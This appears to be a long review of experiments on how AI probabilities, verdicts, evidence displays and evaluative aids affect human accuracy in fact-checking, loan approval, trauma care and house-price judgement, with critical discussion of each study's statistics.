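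The method assumes that accuracy depends only on x, so people would have to do equally well with "70%" whether the AI rated every statement at 70% or rated half of them at 50% and half at 90%.

To estimate the curve, the researchers had 1,501 US adults check 30 statements each in July 2024. The statements came from Wikipedia material, and about 65% were true. GPT-4o, without web access, supplied the probabilities, and participants could search Google. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of a $20 prize, and saw the right answer after each statement. They were right on 73.5% of statements, and the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%. This near equality hides differences between confident and uncertain cases:

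| AI's probability that the statement is true | People right, V(x) | AI's likelier answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

When the AI gives a probability of x, its more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). Where people's accuracy, V(x), is below this, they would do better to copy the AI, and a designer would do better to let the AI decide. This was true when the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%. Between those limits, people were more accurate than the AI, so it was better to let them decide.

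How much the AI should disclose depends on how people's accuracy changes with the probability they see. Suppose the AI rates half of a set of statements at 57% and the other half at 81%. If people see these figures, they get 64% of the first half and 79% of the second half right, an average of 71.5%. If the designer merges the two groups and shows 69% for every statement, people get about 69% right, so showing the separate figures improves accuracy by about 2.5 points.

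The same is true of any two groups if V is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never falls below it. Merging groups then can't raise accuracy, so the AI should disclose its full probability in every case that people decide. The estimated curve was approximately convex.

Precise probabilities can lead people to make less effort. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance, but this loss of effort was too small to outweigh the benefit of the information. In contrast, Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people with a less precise AI made more effort and were more accurate overall.

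### Five policies put to the test

The researchers then used the curve to predict how well five policies would work. They had registered the two-round plan in July 2024 under the title *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), and added an amendment for the second round at the end of August. In September, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each policy:

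| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases and shows its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases and gives no help with the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide every case without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

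(People without help from the AI still saw what share of the statements they might get were true.)

The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, so people's judgement improved accuracy. But once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. V(x) is fairly flat between 33% and 69%, so seeing 45% rather than 60% made little difference to people's accuracy. The confident probabilities would have helped them most, but the AI had already decided those cases.

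Asking people for their own probabilities and combining them with the AI's would not have helped much either. The researchers estimated that the best statistical combination would be right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points more than the best policy. Accuracy would improve substantially only if the AI gave people information that its probability doesn't contain, or if people found more information themselves.

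The AI's probability is more useful when the law or company policy requires people to decide every case, and it raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. People who saw one of only three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) did just as well, at 72.5%. Three were enough because V(x) is close to three straight lines joined together, and merging probabilities along a straight line loses nothing. A traffic-light display might work equally well, but the experiment used numbers to avoid any effect of wording or colour.

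The predictions were good overall, with no error larger than 1.6 points. The largest error matters, though, because it concerns the value of showing people the AI's probability at all. The method predicted that this would improve accuracy by 6.2 points over no help, almost twice the actual 3.5. This is probably because statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people, which violates the assumption that accuracy depends only on x.

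### When a two-way signal is better

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) describe an experiment in which hiding the AI's exact probability made people more accurate. They asked 150 professional loan specialists to approve loans that would be repaid and reject the others, and paid them 10 cents per right answer. One group saw no AI advice, and another saw the AI's probability of repayment. Three more groups saw only whether this probability was above or below a cut-off, which was 30% for one group, 50% for another and 70% for the third.

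Specialists who saw the 50% cut-off did best. They were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact probability and 6 points more accurate than those without the AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those who saw the exact probability.

A cautious specialist might reject an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying, although approval is more likely to be right. If she sees only a two-way signal instead of the probability, she can't tell this applicant from one with a 90% chance, so she approves both. She is more likely to decide correctly with the two-way signal, even though it contains less information.

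The two studies probably reached different results because the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Once the AI's probability was known, their own reading of an application did not help predict repayment. They would have done best by always following the AI, so a display that made them follow it more often was bound to help. In the fact-checking study, people could search the web, which GPT-4o could not do. They did better than the AI when it was uncertain, and a two-way signal would not have shown them which cases those were.

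A calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports this explanation. When they changed the goal from accuracy to getting people to follow the AI, the best display for their fact-checkers was also a two-way signal. But the two studies also differed in task, participants and AI. A direct test would use the same task and vary only whether people had extra information.

Even the best group of specialists did much worse than the AI. Dreyfuss and Hoong report that the 4-point gain closed 40% of the gap between specialists who saw the exact probability and ideal decision-makers. The specialists could have gained the remaining 6 points or so by following the AI every time. The two-way signal is therefore most useful where a person has to make the final decision, because the AI would do better deciding alone.

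Different specialists might also need different cut-offs. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each specialist's cut-off based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points, though this is a prediction from a statistical model. In the fact-checking study, the predicted gain from tailoring the policy to differences between participants was small.

### Overconfidence or neglect of the AI

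Both the radiologists and the fact-checkers underused the AI. According to the two papers, the radiologists did so because they gave too little weight to the AI, and the fact-checkers because they gave too much weight to their own information. For example, 29% of the statements that participants in the first round of the fact-checking study called definitely false were true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky fitted a version of Grether's formula to their fact-checking data and compared the weights with earlier estimates for the radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.87, while the fact-checkers' weights were 0.8 and 1.6. Suppose the starting odds are even, the AI's probability is 80%, and a person's own independent information points to 30%. Bayes' rule gives 63%. Both groups would wrongly overrule the AI, the radiologists at 41% because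 they give it too little weight, and the fact-checkers at 44% because they give their own information too much.

In the fact-checking study, correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI. The fact-checkers' information was close to independent of the AI's, so treating the two as independent (correlation neglect) could do little harm.

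The researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice. This is plausible. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring says that radiologists learn over time how much weight their own impressions deserve. But with only one study of each group, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from expertise rather than the task or the AI.

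The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who underestimates the AI may benefit from seeing how accurate it is, while someone who is overconfident may need to see how often they are wrong. Neither would teach people to allow for information they share with the AI. For that problem, Moehring suggests training AI systems to concentrate on information that people aren't already using, even if this makes the AI less accurate on its own.

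### What a better AI leaves for people to do

GPT-4o was a leading model when the fact-checking experiment took place, but AI models have improved a great deal since. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky therefore estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. They collected its probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and applied the original V(x) curve to them, without running a new experiment on people.

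| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases left to people under the mixed policy | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, the best policy still leaves about one case in seven to people, but their contribution to overall accuracy falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of those cases are near the limits of 33% and 69%, where people are only slightly more accurate than Sol. Requiring people to decide every case would now lower accuracy by more than three points compared with letting Sol decide alone.

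The true contribution could be even smaller. The estimate assumes that people do as well on statements Sol rates at 50% as they did on those GPT-4o rated at 50%. But GPT-4o couldn't search the web, so a person with Google could often settle the statements it rated at 50%. If Sol still rates a statement at 50% after a search, the statement may be ambiguous or hard to check, and a person's search is less likely to help.

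Errors in the data also make the estimate uncertain. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the official answer and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. Sol may therefore make far fewer real mistakes than the figures imply. On the other hand, it tended to give rounded probabilities, which makes it harder to identify cases where a person could help.

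The estimate covers only what people can add when the AI gives them a probability. A model that searches the web could also show them the passages it found, which they could check against the statement.

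## What happens when the AI shows evidence and withholds its verdict?

In fact-checking experiments, people who see only evidence accept fewer of an AI's mistakes than people who also see its verdict and reasoning. They are about as accurate overall, or slightly more so, but they take longer. Evidence did best in the Google DeepMind study, where it helped people new to the task but not practised raters. In an experiment with trauma clinicians, only the aid that included recommendations clearly improved decisions.

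### Source passages or a chatbot's explanation

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal et al., 2023) tested whether people check facts better with source passages or with a chatbot's explanation. Each of 80 crowd workers judged 20 claims, half of them false. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Other crowd workers had written the claims to fool people, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

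There were five groups of 16 people. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search model ranked as most relevant, nearly 1,900 words per claim. Two groups saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, and one of these also saw the paragraphs. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT wrote all the explanations from the same ten paragraphs, so people who saw the paragraphs could read everything the model was given.

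| Display | Right overall | Right where ChatGPT was right | Right where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both answers | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the other two in the row and ChatGPT's accuracy of 78%.)

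On average, passages and explanations helped equally. But where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than people who had no help, and people who read the passages did not. People were faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim compared with two and a half minutes with the passages.

Si and colleagues also looked at how people caught ChatGPT's errors. When people had only the explanation, 41% of their successful rejections came from noticing that it contradicted itself, for instance by calling a claim false and then giving facts that confirmed it. When they also had the passages, 64% came from reading the passages. People without the passages therefore often depended on ChatGPT contradicting itself.

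The search model found every sentence needed to check the claim in only 81.5% of cases, and people who read the passages did much worse in the other cases. They were also more confident than people who read explanations, even when wrong.

The experiment is too small to show much more than this. ChatGPT was wrong on about four of each person's 20 claims, so each figure in the last column is based on roughly 70 judgements. Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages brings no benefit, but the combination probably had the highest overall accuracy of the five displays. With 16 people per group, a four-point lead could easily be chance, so the data don't show whether the combination helps, although no group did better than ChatGPT alone.

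### Ten versions of one fact-check

The study by Jain and colleagues varied how much people saw of each fact-check from a single AI. Everyone, including the unaided group, could also search the web. This made it a harder test of evidence, because to help, the AI's evidence had to be better than what people would find for themselves.

The AI was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. The ten groups had about 72 people each on average. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident:

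| What people saw from the AI | Right overall | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3% or 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search queries and results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | no clear change | 84% | clearly lower |
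| Two opposing outputs, without confidence | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The paper prints two figures for the unaided group, for reasons discussed below.)

The other four displays were the verdict alone, the verdict with its confidence, and the evidence with the AI's reasoning, either with or without the confidence. None of them clearly changed overall accuracy.

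When people saw the reasoning and verdicts along with the evidence, they were about 15 points more accurate where the AI was right and about 16 points less accurate where it was wrong. Since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance. Showing the verdict alone did not cause statistically significant overreliance, though accuracy was also somewhat lower where the AI was wrong.

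With search results and quotations, people did eight points better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. No other display achieved both. People took longest with search results alone, which brought no clear benefit, so picking out a few sentences relevant to the claim may have been the useful step. This fits the idea that an aid helps when it makes an answer easier to verify. But the difference between search results with and without quotations was not statistically significant.

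The evidence still reflected the AI's verdict, even though the screen didn't show it. The researchers took the quotations from one of the AI's 50 runs, chosen from those that reached the majority verdict. So when the AI was wrong, people read quotations from a run that had reached the wrong answer. They still did as well as people without help, perhaps because many of the quotations were sound. The software checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI couldn't invent one.

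The display with two opposing outputs is a simple form of AI debate. It prevented overreliance but also removed the benefit where the AI was right. Jain and colleagues point out that they hadn't trained the model to argue for both sides, and that people had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display, so many may have ignored it. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, explanations for both answers had a similar effect. People accepted fewer errors but benefited less from right answers. The AI argued for each answer in both designs, but an aid can instead sort the evidence by the answer it supports and let the person make the arguments.

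### How firm is the gain from evidence?

The caption of the main chart gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives it as 67.3% in several places. The lower figure also fits the split in the table and is probably correct, so evidence raised accuracy by six points rather than four. About five of the six points came from sentences where the AI was right.

A bigger concern is the number of comparisons. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unaided group, and only the evidence display produced a statistically significant gain (p = 0.023). They don't mention any correction for multiple comparisons. If none of the displays had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value this low. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by nine, gives 0.21, which is far from significant. That correction is rather strict here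 because all nine comparisons use the same unaided group, but the result is still clearly weaker than it looks on its own.

Evidence also significantly outperformed only two of the other eight displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence. The finding that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is much firmer, with a p-value below 0.001 whether or not the display includes the confidence score. The study therefore gives good reason to think that a full display does harm when the AI is wrong, but weaker reason to think that quotations help.

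The claim that evidence did no harm where the AI was wrong is also uncertain. People judged 64.0% of those sentences correctly with evidence and 61.5% without, but the margin of error on a difference like this is about eight points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of about five points to a useful gain. Even a loss of five points would be far smaller than the loss with reasoning and verdicts.

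In the one partial replication, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with new participants, who could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Participants were right 72.4% of the time with evidence and 68.9% without it. The difference was in the same direction as before but smaller, and it could be chance (p = 0.35).

A larger reward reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but the bonus did not reduce it here. People without help probably tried harder for the bonus, since it raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than people without help. The bonus may have been too hard to earn, since the average person got only about 70% right, or people who read a well-sourced argument may see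 no need to check it, whatever the reward.

The bonus also slowed people down without making them clearly more accurate overall. Evidence made people spend longer on each sentence too, but the bonus result suggests that the extra time wasn't the only reason evidence helped.

### Practice and the 91.3% figure

Jain and colleagues got their highest overall accuracy by letting the AI decide some sentences and giving people evidence for the rest. The AI decided the 1,638 sentences on which its confidence was above 62%, and a majority vote of people decided the other 280. This method was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences when the people had search results and quotations, and on 89.3% when they had no help. The AI alone was right on 87.7%.

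The difference between 89.3% and 91.3% comes entirely from the 280 sentences. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time without help and 84.5% with evidence, a gain of 13 points. In the direct comparison of displays, evidence improved individual accuracy by only about six points. Voting can magnify a difference in individual accuracy, but something besides the evidence probably also raised the 84.5%.

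The high accuracy of the votes with evidence may be partly due to practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The unaided votes came from the first wave of the study, while the votes with evidence came from a later wave of 264 people, which was open to everyone who had taken part before. A fair comparison would have needed an unaided group in the later wave, and there wasn't one.

The last wave gives some idea of how much practice could matter. By then, unaided people from the same pool were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Selective automation with these people reached 90.3%, halfway between 89.3% and 91.3%, even though fewer people voted on each sentence, which tends to make a majority less accurate. The people in the last wave had had more practice, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 91.3% was due to practice. But the two-point difference shouldn't be attributed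 to evidence alone.

A smaller problem is that Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best results on these same sentences. They note that they had no separate set to choose it on. The gain over the AI alone might therefore be smaller on new sentences. The threshold still worked with new ratings in the last wave, but the sentences and the AI's answers were the same.

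In the last wave, evidence stopped helping:

| What practised people saw | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Overall accuracy with selective automation |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | no clear change | 90.5% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | no clear change | 89.3% |
| All of these and the AI's confidence | 70.0% | 88.9% |

The full display now made people less accurate than they were without help (p = 0.004). They were 70.0% accurate, almost the same as the 69.8% that newcomers had reached with reasoning and verdicts. If people mostly follow the display, their accuracy will depend more on the AI than on their own skill, so a skilled person has more to lose. This is only one possible reading, because the two groups saw slightly different displays.

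Practice may not explain the whole change, because people were not randomly assigned to gain experience, and those who were good at the task may have been more likely to come back. Some had also worked on fact-checking tasks for other teams at the company. Whatever the cause, an organisation that employs regular fact-checkers should give more weight to results from the last wave than to those from newcomers, and the AI's quotations might add little for its staff.

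On sentences where the AI was more confident, people did better with some of the fuller displays than with evidence alone, as expected when the verdict is usually right. But the AI by itself did better still on those sentences. Jain and colleagues tried varying the display with the AI's confidence, but this brought no further gain. Withholding the verdict therefore made most sense for the cases that remained after the AI had decided the easier ones.

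### Do people look at the evidence?

Evidence can't help people who don't read it, but most people in the experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) at least opened it. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment and takes its trust-questionnaire results from it, so the two don't count as separate evidence.

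The 208 participants each saw eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. For every claim, the screen showed an AI model's verdict, the model's certainty as a percentage and two boxes that opened to show the documents the model had used. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. Instead of an explanation, a control group read a sentence that restated the verdict and the certainty.

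Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share who opened both every time was 83% in the control group, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Some people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents. When asked what they had based each decision on, participants named the evidence 68% of the time, the explanation 52% and the AI's verdict 41%.

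The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's prediction. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that access to evidence lets people judge AI output successfully whatever explanation they see. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it, because every group had the evidence, the verdict and the certainty. People may have done well because they read the documents, because they paid attention to the certainty, or because some of the AI's errors were easy to spot. With only eight claims, four of which the AI got wrong, a few easy ones could have had a large effect.

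People also had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so someone who always chose more research would never be misled but would also never decide whether a claim was true. The researchers had originally asked for a true-or-false answer, but in the first pilot sessions people often read the documents and ignored the AI's output. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit so that people would pay more attention to the AI. The pilot sessions are weak evidence that some people who have good documents don't want a verdict.

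Participants also complained that they didn't know where the documents came from. The researchers had hidden the sources so that people wouldn't judge by reputation, and had told participants that everything was reasonably reliable. Some participants then tried to guess a source's quality from its style, and took statistics as a good sign. Those readers could end up trusting a document full of misleading numbers.

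Far fewer people look at evidence when it comes as links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI, some with three links to web pages. People clicked on at least one link in only 22% to 28% of cases. The gap between this and Warren and colleagues' 64% is wider than it looks, because the 64% refers to people who opened everything every time.

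Several differences could account for it. Opening a box on the same page takes less effort than following a link to a website. The boxes also contained the documents the AI had used, while Kim and colleagues took their links from a separate search tool. People might also have taken fact-checking more seriously than a set of trivia questions. An experiment that put the same material behind links for one group and in boxes for another would show how much the layout matters.

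Even so, links made a difference in the experiment by Kim and colleagues:

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(The last column follows from the other two, because the AI's answers were right half of the time.)

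When people saw only the answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so a wrong answer usually matched what people already believed. Adding an explanation made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. Adding links made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones.

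Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, so at least some people must have read the pages and changed their minds. 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. Some participants said that an answer with links seemed more trustworthy, but credibility alone should have increased agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. If the whole reduction came from the 28% of cases in which people clicked, clicking changed the outcome in more than a third of those cases.

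The conditions were favourable because all the links led to real, relevant pages, which isn't always true of chatbots outside experiments. Participants also always saw the AI's answer, so the experiment shows that adding sources to a verdict helps, but not what would happen if people saw only the sources.

### Trauma clinicians

An experiment in emergency medicine suggests the opposite. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two decision aids for treating injured children. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency and critical care doctors, and a nurse practitioner, from six US health systems. Each listened to reports on 12 simulated patients, based on real cases, and had to decide within a short time limit whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

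For three patients, the clinicians had no help. For another three, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. For the remaining six, the same display added a risk level and a recommendation for each treatment after the report ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made nine of its 12 recommendations correct.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a right decision | 95% interval | p-value |
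|---|---|---|---|
| Information alone against no help | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 | 0.33 |
| Information and recommendations against no help | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Information and recommendations against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 | 0.15 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means the odds of a right decision were 1.8 times as high. Clinicians were right about 56% of the time without help, so a ratio of 1.80 would raise their accuracy to about 70%, and a ratio of 1.26 to about 62%.

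The two aids didn't differ significantly from each other (last row), so the results don't show that recommendations work and information doesn't. The interval for information alone also includes an effect as large as the one for recommendations. That interval is wide partly because each clinician used information alone for only three patients, half as many as for the other aid.

The recommendations themselves also seem to explain only part of the effect. In about a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. When a correct recommendation appeared in time, clinicians changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of 203 decisions. They changed a right answer to the wrong one in 2 of the 71 decisions where an incorrect recommendation appeared.

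The two displays were also identical until the report ended. Clinicians who settled on an answer before that point were right 64% of the time if a recommendation was due to follow and 55% if it wasn't. The recommendation can't have caused that difference directly. Part of it could arise because the early answers exclude clinicians who later corrected a mistake, but too few did so to account for most of it. The rest may be chance, or clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected the AI to give its own opinion.

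The "information" here also differs from the evidence in the fact-checking studies. A quotation from the web can give people facts they didn't know, but the trauma display mostly repeated what the clinicians had just heard, in a form that was easier to take in. Several clinicians said they used it to review the findings or check their own logic. Such a display can help someone who has missed or forgotten a detail, but it adds little for someone who has followed the whole report. The recommendation could give the clinicians something new because it drew on a statistical model and the known outcome of the case.

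Mastrianni and colleagues also gave clinicians little time to weigh the evidence, only 30 seconds after the end of each report. In the fact-checking studies, evidence took time to use because people had to read it and reach a conclusion themselves. In about half of all decisions, the clinicians had chosen an initial answer before they heard the physical examination findings, and neither aid slowed them down. Information may have little effect on someone who has already decided unless it openly conflicts with their answer, and a recommendation makes such a conflict hard to miss. One emergency doctor said that even a wrong recommendation was useful because "it forces me to stop and think".

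## Does evidence for and against each option beat a recommendation?

In one experiment, people judging house prices made slightly better estimates and accepted fewer of an AI's mistakes when they saw evidence for and against every possible answer instead of a recommendation. In another, people judging incomes got no measurable benefit from a similar aid. The AI was wrong half the time in the first experiment and about a quarter of the time in the second, which may account for much of the difference.

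### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller calls aids of this kind evaluative AI. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you suggest. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But they were choosing between imaginary friends, and Miller expects people to like a real evaluative aid less, because it gives them more to think about.

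His main argument draws on research by Klein and colleagues, who studied how experts make decisions and concluded that they use intuition to pick out a few likely options, then look for evidence for each in turn. A doctor looking at a mark on a patient's skin might think of three diseases and check for signs of each. If an AI tells her "melanoma", she also has to work out why it said so, and may focus on that instead of on the patient. She may also fixate on melanoma, looking only for evidence that supports it and forgetting the other two diseases.

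In Miller's view, ordinary explanations don't solve this problem because they justify the AI's answer. If the doctor asks why the AI chose melanoma over a harmless mole, she gets reasons for melanoma and against a mole, but no reasons for a mole, even if the mark is one.

Miller therefore proposes three changes. The aid gives no recommendation, though it may narrow the list of options. It gives evidence for and against each option. The person decides which options to examine, and when. In his mock-up for skin lesions, the aid highlights three of seven diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, sees the evidence for it (the lesion's position on the back, its colour, its scarring and its occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour).

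A designer could make any of these changes without the others, and one of the studies Miller cites supports only the second. Rudolph studied trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show evidence against the leading option, but a weaker reason to hide which option the AI ranks highest, since an aid could name that option and then give the best case against it.

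Miller would reserve evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that come up rarely, leave time to think, and have a person accountable for them. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, but argues that people are more likely to use an aid that they control and that fits the way they already think.

### The weight of a finding

Le and colleagues, who built and tested an aid along these lines, used a statistic called the weight of evidence to decide how strongly each finding counts for or against an option:

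weight = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

Suppose 60% of patients with a certain skin disease have bleeding, compared with 20% of patients without it. The ratio is 3, and the weight of the finding is the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 1.1. A finding that is equally likely with or without the disease has a weight of zero, and one that is more likely without the disease has a negative weight. If 30% of patients with the disease have itching, compared with 60% of patients without it, the ratio is 0.5 and the weight is about −0.7.

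The weights of independent findings add up. A patient with both bleeding and itching has a total weight of about 0.4, which multiplies the odds of disease by 1.5. If 20% of patients have the disease, the odds start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%. On the screen, the doctor might see a long bar for bleeding on the positive side and a shorter one for itching on the negative side.

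If bleeding and scarring usually occur together in patients with the disease, adding both weights in full counts some information twice. A designer can avoid this by calculating the weight of scarring only among patients who also bleed, but then the size of each bar depends on which finding is counted first.

The weights also leave out how common each disease is. In the example, the evidence favours the disease on balance, but its probability is still only 27%. Another disease that started at 60% would have a 50% chance after evidence that counted against it by the same amount. Someone who compared only the bars would choose the less likely disease.

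Like the quotations in the study by Jain and colleagues, the bars still reflect the AI's opinion, because the option with the most evidence in its favour is often the one the AI would have recommended.

### Judging house prices

In an experiment published in 2024, Le and colleagues asked 302 people, recruited online, to estimate how likely it was that each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on facts such as age, location and construction quality. The researchers chose houses so that the AI was right on six of the 12, and was confident about half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. Participants earned at least £4, plus £2 if they got nine or more right, which they couldn't do by always agreeing with the AI.

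One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw evidence about the AI's preferred price range but was not told which range that was. The third saw evidence for and against all three ranges but no recommendation.

| What people saw | Brier score | Agreed with the AI where it was right | Agreed with the AI where it was wrong | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.290 | 82% | 74% | 17.9 minutes |
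| Evidence without the option it referred to | 0.295 | 59% | 54% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against every option | 0.267 | 76% | 53% | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for and against every option did significantly better than both other groups. They beat the group with recommendations by about a third of a standard deviation and took no longer.

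People who saw evidence on every option agreed with the AI less often, and their agreement depended more on whether it was right. They agreed with it 22 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with only eight points for people who saw a recommendation. Some of the 22-point gap could come from people's own knowledge of houses, which would lead them to the right answer more often than to any particular wrong one. The experiment had no group working without help, so it can't show how much.

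The published figures also don't show which group chose the right price range more often, because someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer can still pick the other wrong one. Accuracy could have been anywhere from 38% to 61% with evidence on every option, and from 41% to 54% with a recommendation. The Brier scores show only that people's probabilities were closer to the truth, partly because they were less confident when wrong.

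The group that didn't know which option the evidence referred to did worst, probably because the bars were hard to interpret. In a second experiment, people shown this display often ignored the evidence and judged from the facts about the house. Withholding a recommendation may therefore help little unless people can see which option each piece of evidence supports.

In that second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new people to explain every answer, and sorted 1,031 usable responses by whether the person had used the AI's evidence. For 10 of the 12 houses, people used it most often when they had evidence for and against every option. Some noticed that two price ranges had similar support and concluded that the AI was unsure. But Le and colleagues had run this experiment separately because explaining an answer makes people think harder about it, so the responses don't show how much people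 would have used the evidence without being asked to explain.

Evidence can mislead people even when the aid makes no recommendation. For one expensive house, the AI's evidence was all in favour of "medium" and strongly against "high", and everyone who saw evidence on every option wrongly chose "medium". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence and leave the problem to future work.

### From houses to skin images

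The facts used to estimate house prices come in a table, but with an image, the software has to find features that a person can recognise before it can calculate their weights. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes EvaSkan, a web application for magnified images of skin lesions. The user uploads an image, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees the evidence for and against it. The application can use named or unnamed visual features. If the features are unnamed, users have to decide for themselves what each one is.

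*Domain 2*, an online supplement to the skin-cancer study by Le and colleagues, lists seven features, including reddish structures, whitish veils and irregular dots. Two have the same name, "irregular pigmentation", and a third is "dark irregular pigmentation". A doctor might not be able to tell how these differ, or might suspect that the aid is counting one sign three times. Another feature is lines formed by hair. If the AI treated hair as evidence of cancer, a doctor could notice and discount it with this display, but not with a recommendation alone.

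In the skin study, participants viewed eight images with a recommendation-based aid and eight with evidence for and against. For each image, they gave a likelihood for each of the seven diagnoses. They then said which aid they preferred and answered interview questions, including how good the evidence was and whether they had looked for their own in the image.

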